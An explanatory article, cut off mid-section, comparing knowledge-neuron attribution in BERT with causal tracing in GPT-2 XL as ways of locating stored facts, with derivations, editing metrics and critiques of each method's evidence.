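# Causal tracing and knowledge neurons: two ways of locating stored facts in decoder-only language models

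## What does it mean to locate a fact in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It can supply facts without storing them in a table. For example, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Whatever produces this answer must be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version, has 1.5 billion of them. Locating a fact means finding which parts of the network are responsible for the answer. Researchers want to know this for its own sake, and also because they might then be able to correct a fact where it is stored, without retraining the model or damaging the rest of what it has learned.

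Two methods for locating facts have given different answers. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) scored individual neurons in BERT by how much they contributed to a fact, and found the important ones mostly in the top layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) corrupted the prompt's representation inside GPT-2, restored internal states one at a time, and located facts in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

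Both groups write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test a model for a fact, both give it a prompt containing the subject and the relation and check whether it supplies the object. This notion of a fact is narrow, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

### From prompt to prediction

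GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, as are Llama and most other current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, and an uncommon word such as "Needle" may come out as two. The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. From then on every token position has a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and each layer adds two terms to it:

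$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of attention, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). Information passes between positions only through attention, which takes a weighted mix of vectors from several positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "of", into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

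The two positions that matter most in this prompt are the last subject token, which is the final piece of "Needle", and the prediction position, "of", where the model produces its answer.

In a decoder-only model, the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at "Needle" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "opened to the public in". If the model retrieves anything at that position, it retrieves information about the Space Needle in general, because the relation can affect only later positions.

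Unlike a decoder, BERT makes its prediction at a special mask token that marks a blank, and every position can use the words on both sides. One of the prompt templates that Dai and colleagues used is "[Y] and its product [X]", where Y is the answer and X the subject. BERT can fill in the company because the mask position has access to the product's name, whereas a decoder would have to predict the company before receiving any information about the product. BERT's vector at the subject can also depend on the relation, even when the relation comes after the subject, because attention can bring in information from the right.

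### What counts as a neuron

Both methods locate facts in the MLPs, which also hold most of the model's weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that MLPs hold two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, with $8d^2$ per layer compared with $4d^2$ for attention, where $d$ is the length of the model's vectors.

The classic MLP, which BERT and GPT-2 share, has two weight matrices. Leaving out bias terms and normalisation, its formula is:

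$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The first matrix expands the input $x$ from $d$ numbers to $m$ numbers, usually with $m = 4d$. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately. It may be ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, or GELU, a smooth relative of it. The second matrix brings the result back to length $d$. A neuron is one of the $m$ numbers after $\sigma$ and just before $W_{\text{out}}$. With $k_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{out}}$, this gives:

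$$n_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i v_i$$

The weights $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the same for every text, while the activation $n_i$ is specific to one position in one run. Dai and colleagues examined BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so there are 36,864 candidate neurons at the masked position alone.

Llama-style models use a gated MLP instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix with two and multiplied their outputs entry by entry. The variant called SwiGLU, which *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) describes as the common choice in modern transformers, has this form:

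$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. The gated versions use three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut $m$ by a third to keep the number of weights constant, from 3,072 to 2,048 in the models tested. The gated versions predicted missing text somewhat better (a log-perplexity of 1.636 for SwiGLU against 1.677 for ReLU, where lower is better), but Shazeer offered no explanation.

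What is a neuron now? The counterpart of the old $n_i$ is the product of the two factors:

$$n_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i)$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th columns of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. This product is what enters the last matrix, and *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise treats the vector of products as the MLP's intermediate state. But the neuron has changed its character. With ReLU it is never negative, and with GELU it barely falls below zero, so that it adds $v_i$ to the stream or does next to nothing. A gated neuron can take a large value of either sign, because $x \cdot u_i$ can, and a large negative value subtracts $v_i$. It also responds to two directions in the input and not to one, and it falls silent if either factor is zero. Someone who scores only the gate will therefore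 get a different ranking from someone who scores the product.

### Two readings of the MLP as a memory

The sum $\sum_i n_i v_i$ resembles a lookup table. Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. The MLP weights each value by how closely the input matches its key, then returns the sum. They tested the idea on a 16-layer model that predicts the next word from a prefix. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, ten per layer, they collected the 25 training prefixes that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the patterns mostly involved wording, such as prefixes that end in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they more often involved topics, such as television shows.

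The evidence on the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each $v_i$ into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top word with the word that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10 and matched in up to 3.5% of cases in higher layers. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but the great majority of neurons still had no match. The results also give little support to the idea that each fact has its own neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of examples the layer's top word differed from every neuron's top word.

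Dai and colleagues build on this per-neuron reading: if each neuron is a memory, a fact should belong to a few of them, and one can look for those few. Meng and colleagues depart from it explicitly. They treat the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s, in which a key is the entire vector of $m$ activations that the subject produces, and not the incoming weights of one neuron. Put the keys for many subjects into the rows of a matrix $K$ and the outputs that should follow them into the rows of $V$. The matrix then stores all the pairs at once in so far as

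$$KW_{\text{out}} \approx V$$

and the best fit in the least-squares sense is $W_{\text{out}} = K^{+}V$, where $K^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$. Recall is exact if the keys are linearly independent. Otherwise the pairs interfere with one another to some degree.

The two readings coincide only if a subject activates a single neuron, since the output is then a multiple of that neuron's $v_i$. With hundreds of active neurons, they differ and imply different edits for correcting a fact. Changing one row $v_i$ alters the output for every text that activates neuron $i$, whatever its subject, whereas a change spread over the whole matrix can have a large effect for the Space Needle's pattern of activations and a small one for most other patterns. Gating does not determine which reading is right, because both apply to a gated MLP, whose last step is still a matrix multiplying a vector of neuron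 activations.

### Three claims behind the word "located"

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes localising as the search for components that are "responsible for a particular behavior or encode specific information". Showing that a component is responsible for a behavior requires different evidence from showing that it encodes information. Work on editing adds a third claim, that the component's weights store the fact.

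A part affects the answer if changing it changes the probability of "Seattle". Researchers can test this by setting a neuron's activation to zero and running the model again. Many parts would pass this test without having anything to do with the Space Needle, such as a neuron that makes city names in general more likely after "in the city of". Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that scored high across several wordings of the same fact, to drop those that express grammar or vocabulary. A neuron that fails the test may still normally contribute to the answer, because another part may compensate when it is set to zero.

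A part of the model carries the information if its activation in a particular run contains what the model needs to output "Seattle" rather than "Chicago". To test this, one can hide the subject from the model, restore the part's activation from an undamaged run, and see whether the answer returns. Passing this test doesn't show that the part stores the fact. The vector at "of" after the last layer is bound to pass, because the model reads its answer directly from that vector. Meng and colleagues call strong effects just before the prediction unsurprising.

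The claim about storage concerns weights, because activations disappear when the run ends and a fact that survives from one prompt to the next must depend on something permanent. If an MLP in a middle layer stores the Space Needle's location, then its weights turn a representation of the Space Needle into an output that leads to "Seattle", and the model relies on them to do so. Meng and colleagues therefore treat tracing as only half of the argument. They also change the weights with ROME, an editor that writes one new fact into one MLP matrix. A successful edit shows that the matrix can hold a fact about the Space Needle, but the old answer may still have come from somewhere else, with the new signal outweighing it.

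### How researchers score an edit

Suppose that an editor changes the example fact to (Space Needle, located in, Paris). Four measures describe how well the edit has worked.

| Measure | Example prompt | Answer wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Space Needle is in the city of | Paris |
| Generalisation | The city where the Space Needle stands is | Paris |
| Specificity | Pike Place Market is in the city of | Seattle |
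| Portability | The country where the Space Needle stands is | France |

Efficacy is the rate at which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, and generalisation is the same rate over rewordings. Specificity is the extent to which other facts stay unchanged, including other facts about the Space Needle, such as its height. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, introduced portability because rewordings often change only a few words. Portability measures whether the edit carries over to another name for the subject, to the reversed question, and to a conclusion one step away, as with France above. The last test is fair only if the model already has the linking fact, here that Paris is in France, so they discarded cases where it did not. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) includes the same condition in its definition. Reversal is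 an especially demanding test for ROME. Meng and colleagues report that its edits work in only one direction, so changing a fact both ways takes two edits.

Three datasets supply most of the prompts. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of factual questions, and editing studies pair each one with a rewording and an unrelated fact. CounterFact, compiled by Meng and colleagues, contains 21,919 false statements for an editing method to insert, each typically with two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnowEdit, which combines six datasets that cover inserting, modifying and erasing knowledge.

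Scores with the same name are not always comparable. On zsRE, an edit counts as effective if the new object is the model's most probable answer. On CounterFact, the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, so an edit passes if the model assigns 4% to "Paris" (new), 3% to "Seattle" (old) and 20% to a third word. By this standard, GPT-2 XL scores 22.2% on efficacy before any edits. KnowEdit combines efficacy and generalisation into a single score, "edit success".

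The specificity test in zsRE has a different weakness. Its unrelated facts come from so wide a range that the test rarely detects damage from an edit. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, every editor scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, while the unedited model scored 24.2%. CounterFact tests subjects that share the old object, such as Pike Place Market, because an edit is more likely to affect them by mistake.

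How the model produces its answer also matters. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer when scoring each later one, which a user would never do. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that editors that change weights performed poorly when the models had to generate their answers unaided.

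## How does the knowledge-neuron method pick out neurons?

Dai and colleagues work with fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", where BERT should predict "Dublin". For each wording of a fact, their method scores every MLP neuron at the blank and keeps those with high scores. The fact's knowledge neurons are the ones kept for most of the wordings.

### The score of a single neuron

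Take one neuron, and let $\bar n$ be its activation when BERT reads the prompt normally. One can overwrite this activation with any other number $z$, let the rest of the network run as usual, and record the probability of the correct answer:

$$P(z) = p(\text{Dublin} \mid \text{prompt},\ n = z)$$

$P(\bar n)$ is the ordinary probability, and $P(0)$ is the probability with the neuron's activation set to zero. The slope $P'(z)$ measures how sensitive the probability is to a small change in the activation at $z$.

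A simple score would be the slope at $\bar n$ multiplied by $\bar n$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how such a score can fail. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only reason why the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that represents the absence of the input (for images, a black picture) and adds up the slopes on the way to the actual value. Knowledge attribution applies this to a neuron, with zero as the baseline:

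$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = \bar n \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar n)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its actual value. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a Riemann sum over 20 evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) \approx \frac{\bar n}{20} \sum_{s=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{s}{20}\,\bar n\right)$$

The integral has a simple exact value. Substituting $z = \alpha \bar n$, so that $dz = \bar n\, d\alpha$, gives

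$$\mathrm{Attr}(n) = \int_0^{\bar n} P'(z)\, dz = P(\bar n) - P(0)$$

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, and 0.52 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is 0.08 whatever happens in between. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point in general terms: when the input differs from the baseline in one variable only, that variable's score equals the whole change in output.

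So the formula that Dai and colleagues give is zero ablation, written as an integral. One run with the neuron silenced would produce the same number without the error of a 20-step sum. The slope may not vary much between zero and the neuron's original activation. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, in *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, intervened on neurons one by one and found that the probabilities of output tokens respond linearly to activations. Where that holds, the simple score (slope times activation) would also come close to the effect of ablation.

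The choice of zero as the baseline is open to dispute. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero, because the scores then divide up the prediction itself. But setting one of BERT's 36,864 candidate neurons to zero leaves the others working, so the probability of "Dublin" usually stays close to where it was. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), a study of knowledge neurons across languages, also argues that neurons with an activation of zero still contain information. A related problem arises when a neuron is always on, with an activation of about 2 on nearly every text. Setting it to zero puts the network in an unusual state, and the neuron may get a high score for "Dublin" even if its activation doesn't distinguish Ireland from other countries. Using the neuron's average activation over many texts as the baseline would reduce this problem.

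### One neuron or a whole layer

The identity with zero ablation depends on moving one neuron at a time. Integrated gradients normally move many variables together, and the method that inspired knowledge attribution does so too. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scale all the attention weights of a layer from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, and at each step compute the slope for every weight. The counterpart for an MLP layer, with $\bar{\mathbf n}$ for the vector of all its activations at the blank, is:

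$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar n_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{\mathbf n})}{\partial n_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{Attr}_i = P(\bar{\mathbf n}) - P(\mathbf 0)$$

The second equation states the property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The scores of the layer's 3,072 neurons add up to the effect of silencing them all at once, but a single neuron's score need not match the effect of silencing that neuron alone.

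Two simple functions show how much the scores can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use the first to compare attribution methods. The second is their flat-topped function with two inputs instead of one.

| Function and actual values | Scores when each input moves alone | Scores when both move together | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
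| $\min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 |

The function in the first row needs both inputs, so removing either one reduces the output to zero. But when the inputs grow together, $x_1$ is always the smaller and gets all the credit. In the second row, the inputs are interchangeable. Removing one has no effect because the other is enough, so single ablation misses both, while the joint path divides the credit between them. If BERT stores a fact in several neurons that can substitute for one another, varying the neurons one at a time may miss all of them.

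The printed formula of Dai and colleagues fixes only the one neuron, as in single ablation, but the joint path is a more plausible explanation of their running time, though this is only indirect evidence. Taken literally, the formula requires 20 slopes for each of 36,864 neurons, or 737,280 per prompt. On the joint path, one backward pass yields the slopes for a whole layer, since, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes, standard software is built to find the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs. Twelve layers at 20 steps each then need only 240 passes per prompt. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts on V100 graphics processors, which is about 160 passes per second for the joint path or about 500,000 slopes per second for the literal formula. Hao and colleagues report about one second per 128-token text for their own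 method on the same type of processor. If that time covers all 12 layers, it is 240 passes per second, much closer to the joint-path rate.

With single paths, a score of 0.08 means that silencing the neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer by eight percentage points. With a joint path, the same score is the neuron's share of the layer's contribution, and silencing the neuron may lower the probability by more, by less or not at all. The two kinds of path can also rank neurons differently and so select different ones. To find out which one an implementation uses, one has to check its code.

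### From scores to knowledge neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. If the highest score is 0.10, the cut-off is 0.02. Because the threshold is relative, at least one neuron passes whenever any score is positive, even if no neuron has much effect on the answer. Neurons with negative scores, which make the answer less likely, never pass.

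To remove neurons that respond to grammar or vocabulary rather than to the fact, Dai and colleagues rely on the assumptions that all wordings of a fact use the same knowledge neurons and that sufficiently varied wordings do not share the irrelevant neurons. The wordings come from PARAREL, an expert-made collection of prompt templates. The researchers kept the 34 of its 38 relations that had at least four templates, which gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts, or about nine per fact.

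A neuron initially has to pass in more than 70% of a fact's prompts, which means at least seven out of nine. The researchers then raise or lower this percentage in steps of 5 points, separately for each relation, until the relation's facts have between two and five knowledge neurons on average. The researchers therefore largely choose the size of the final set. Finding about four knowledge neurons for a fact is not evidence that BERT uses about four neurons to recall it, because a different target range would have produced a different number.

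The filter can remove a neuron that depends on one wording, but not one that helps in every wording for some other reason, such as favouring capital cities whenever a prompt asks for a capital. Catching such a neuron requires prompts that ask for a different fact in the same words, for example "The capital of France is ___". *knowledge-neurons*, an open-source replication of the method, lists negative examples of this kind as a planned addition. The example in its documentation shows that the choice of prompts also matters. It includes several sentences about the capital of France along with "The eiffel tower is situated in ___", which asks for a separate fact with the same answer. The prompts mainly have "Paris" in common, so a neuron that simply promotes that word would pass the filter.

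### What the neurons did in BERT

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact in BERT-base, most in the topmost layers. The fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had two, in the layers labelled 9 and 10, while (Kuwait, continent, Asia) had four, one as low as layer 6. BERT-base is small and old by today's standards, and these results matter mainly as the origin of the idea.

For comparison, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also selects neurons by activation alone, with the same filter and the same target of two to five neurons per fact. This gave an average of 3.96. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. For neurons selected by activation, the averages were 2.85 for the same relation and 1.92 for different relations. Knowledge attribution therefore finds neurons that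 are much more specific to a relation than activation does. They are less clearly specific to a fact, because two facts with the same relation share nearly a third of their knowledge neurons on average.

The main experiment changed the activations of all of a fact's knowledge neurons at once. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35 or rise to about 0.66. For the neurons selected by activation, setting the activations to zero lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

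If the scores come from single paths, each neuron was selected because silencing it lowers the probability, so a drop after silencing four of them is unsurprising. Scores from a joint path make the test somewhat more independent. Doubling is more informative in either case, because the scoring doesn't cover activations above a neuron's actual value. Doubling also adds about as much probability as silencing removes, which fits the linear response that Zhao and colleagues describe.

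The comparison group was easy to beat because activation doesn't depend on the answer. Ranking by activation gives the same neurons whether the question is what promotes "Dublin" or "Cork". A harder comparison would have used neurons with a known effect on some other city. Silencing the knowledge neurons also leaves about 71% of the answer's probability, which must come from the rest of the network. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a relation whose neurons are more widely spread would require changes to more of them, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

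The replication in *knowledge-neurons* used a closely related model, the uncased version of BERT-base, and got broadly similar results for both silencing and doubling. Silencing affected unrelated facts slightly more than in the original. According to the documentation, this may be because some of the "unrelated" prompts expressed the same fact in another form.

### Which texts activate the neurons

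Dai and colleagues also tested whether knowledge neurons respond to their fact in ordinary writing. They used Bing to collect up to ten texts per fact that mention both the subject and the object, 210,217 in all, and another 266,020 that had to mention the subject but not necessarily the object. They blanked out the object in the first group and a random word in the second. A third group was made up of randomly sampled prompts.

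| Text | Average activation, knowledge neurons | Average activation, neurons selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object present, object blanked out | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Subject present, random word blanked out | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons selected by activation are active on all the texts. The knowledge neurons do distinguish the texts, but the first two groups differ in two ways. Only the texts in the first group mention the subject and object together, and only those texts have the answer as the missing word. A neuron that becomes active whenever BERT is about to predict "Dublin" would produce the same contrast, even if it had no connection with Ireland. A test of whether the neurons respond to the fact or to the predicted word would need texts in which "Dublin" is the missing word but the fact is absent.

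Individual texts offer some evidence of this kind. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland (up to 6.36), and least active on a sentence about enjoying a "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city (−0.30). All of these sentences contain both names, but only the first group states the relation. However, the published examples cover only three facts, with two texts from each end of the scale, and the sentences also differ in how strongly the context suggests that a city fills the blank. Some of the averages are as low as −0.59, while the GELU function never goes below about −0.17, so these numbers cannot be activations after GELU. They are most likely the values that enter it.

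### Rewriting a fact

The KN edit starts from a fact's knowledge neurons and drops those that at least 10% of the relation's other facts share. For each neuron that remains, it changes the neuron's row $v_i$ of the output matrix:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}}$$

$e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the word embeddings of the old and new answers. Dai and colleagues set the two factors, 1 and 8, by hand. The rule makes sense because BERT transforms its final vector once more and scores each candidate word by comparing the result with that word's embedding. Moving the residual stream toward the embedding of "Cork" therefore tends to make "Cork" more probable, especially if few layers follow.

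Every edited row receives the same addition. If $S$ is the set of edited neurons in a layer, the layer's output at the blank changes by

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in S} n_i\Big)\,(8\,e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

The strength of the edit depends on how active the neurons are, and its direction is always the same. The change doesn't depend on what the rows contained before. The method drops neurons that many facts share because editing them would affect those facts too.

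For the test, Dai and colleagues drew ten facts per relation that BERT already knew and tried to replace each fact's object with another of the same type, such as one city with another. Editing about four neurons per fact changed BERT's top prediction to the intended answer in 34.4% of cases and to a third answer in 14.1%, for a total of 48.5%. Making the same change to an equal number of random neurons altered 4.7% of predictions and never produced the intended answer.

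An efficacy of 34.4% is low for an editor, but it was notable in 2021 for a method that changes a few rows without any training. It is weaker evidence that those rows stored the fact. A random neuron is often nearly inactive at the blank, and by the formula above, editing an inactive neuron has almost no effect. Neurons in the same upper layers that were as active as the edited ones would have been a better control, because editing them might have worked just as well.

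Dai and colleagues measured side effects by perplexity, which for a single missing word is the inverse of the geometric mean probability of the correct word, so lower is better. They reported little harm to other facts. Even edits to random neurons raised perplexity by 10.1 on prompts with the same relation and by 4.3 on other prompts. The researchers gave no separate score for generalisation and did not test portability. Later studies tested the same rule on GPT-2 XL against editors such as ROME.

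### Erasing a relation

Dai and colleagues also tried to remove an entire relation, with privacy in mind. They chose four relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they found the knowledge neurons for all its facts and took the 20 that occurred most often. They then set $v_i$ to zero for these neurons, which amounts to a permanent zero ablation, since the neurons no longer add anything to the stream on any text.

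| Relation erased | Its perplexity before and after | Perplexity of other relations before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 → 2,996.0 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 → 5,202.0 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

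In each case, predictions for the erased relation worsened far more than predictions for the others, which is good evidence that the 20 neurons matter to that relation in particular. But "erased" overstates the result. For citizenship, perplexity rose from 28.0 to 38.3, which means the average probability of the correct country fell from about 3.6% to about 2.6%, so BERT still predicts citizenship almost as well as before. For places of birth, the average probability was only about 0.07% at the start, so it had little room to fall. The test also provides no evidence about single facts, because it deliberately uses the neurons that a relation's facts share, which the KN edit tries to avoid.

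Dai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their prompts have a single-word blank, so the method would have to be extended to handle longer answers. They studied facts only as answers to such prompts, although a text can express knowledge less directly, and they leave open whether a transformer can use a stored fact in reasoning. They also did not examine how knowledge neurons interact, which the method's score cannot show because it is computed by changing one neuron's activation at a time.

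## How does causal tracing pick out layers and tokens?

Causal tracing measures how much of a correct prediction one internal state can restore after the researcher spoils the prediction by hiding the subject. These states are much larger units than the single neurons whose contribution to a correct prediction is measured by knowledge attribution. In GPT-2 XL, each state is a vector of 1,600 numbers, and there is one for every token position at every layer.

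Causal tracing comes from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to gender bias in language models. For example, changing "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" shifts the model's next word from "she" towards "he". They measured how much of the bias passes through particular neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) and how much flows directly from the input. They found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. Meng and colleagues applied the same analysis to facts, but reported only the effects that pass through a chosen state because the direct effects were noisy and uninformative.

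### Three runs of one prompt

GPT-2 XL should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the state $h_i^{(l)}$ at every position $i$ and layer $l$.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer:

$$h_i^{(0)} \leftarrow h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon \qquad \text{for every subject token } i$$

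The noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian with a mean of zero, and its standard deviation is three times that of the token embeddings in ordinary text. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The noise hides which building the prompt is about but leaves "is in downtown" intact. Since the result depends on the noise sample, Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten random samples for each prompt.

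The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher overwrites the corrupted state at one position and layer with the state saved from the clean run. The later layers then run without further changes. Restoring the state at the last piece of "Needle" does not repair "Space", so attention in later layers can still bring in corrupted information from that word. The researcher repeats this for every position and layer. Eight tokens and 48 layers give 384 states to test, or 3,840 restored runs with ten noise samples.

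Two differences in the probability of the correct answer summarise the outcome:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

TE is the total effect of hiding the subject, and IE is the indirect effect of one state. In an invented example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so TE is 0.50.

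| State restored | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| "is", layer 3 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Last piece of "Needle", layer 15 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| "downtown", last layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Restoring the state at "Needle" recovers 48% of what the noise removed. The last row equals the total effect by construction, because the model's answer is computed from that state. The indirect effects are not separate shares of the total effect, and here they add up to 0.75, which is more than the total. They overlap because states along the same route through the network carry much of the same information.

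### The traces of GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already recall. To find them, they ran the model on prompts built from CounterFact and kept the texts in which its continuation gave the correct object before any other capitalised word. The results are of interest today mainly because they started this line of work.

The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs, and the reported average total effect is 18.6 percentage points. The remaining 8.47% is what the model can guess from the other words of the prompt. The largest average effects were as follows, with layers numbered from 0 to 47.

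| What they restored | Position | Centre of the effect | Average indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Last subject token | Layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | Layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Prediction position | Layer 32 | 8.0 |

Restoring a single middle-layer state, several words before the answer, recovered nearly half of the total effect. MLPs contributed far more than attention at this position, while attention mattered most at the prediction position.

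These averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective group of MLP outputs separately for each prompt, the probability of the answer rose to 23.6% on average, close to the clean level. The best single location across prompts raised it to only 15.0%. Some of this gap is due to chance, since the highest of several hundred noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, but the best location probably also differs between facts.

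### Why ten layers at once

Meng and colleagues first restored the output of one MLP or one attention module at a time, and found generally negligible effects. Restoring a state in the residual stream has a much larger effect because that state includes the outputs of all the earlier layers at that position, rather than just one. The researchers therefore restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together, from four below a central layer to five above it, and plotted the result at the central layer.

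Using a window of ten layers makes the effect visible but lowers the resolution. A peak at layer 17 refers to layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so the curve would look smooth even if the effect varied sharply from layer to layer. The 6.6 points are also the joint effect of ten MLPs and can't be attributed to any one of them.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured the effect of restoring windows of layers instead of single layers. Activation patching is a common name for copying internal states from one run into another. They restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, summed the effects within each window, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the whole window at once. If the layers acted independently, the two would be about equal.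 At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak around layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for the larger effect of restoring a window of layers. Restoring the whole window keeps corrupted information from entering the residual stream through any of its MLPs, which restoring one layer cannot do. The layers may also perform a step together that none can perform alone, in which case the larger effect is real but belongs to the group. Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

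### Freezing the MLPs

Restoring MLP outputs shows that they contain useful information about the subject, but the model might also get that information another way. Meng and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect of a restored state depends on the MLPs after it. They recorded each MLP's output at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored the clean state at one layer, as before, but fixed the later MLPs at that token to their recorded outputs. Attention could still respond to the restored state.

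States in the lowest layers lost their effect under this treatment, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that an early state identifies the Space Needle but doesn't yet contain what the model needs to produce "Seattle". The middle MLPs would then add this information, after which later MLPs at that token are no longer needed. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

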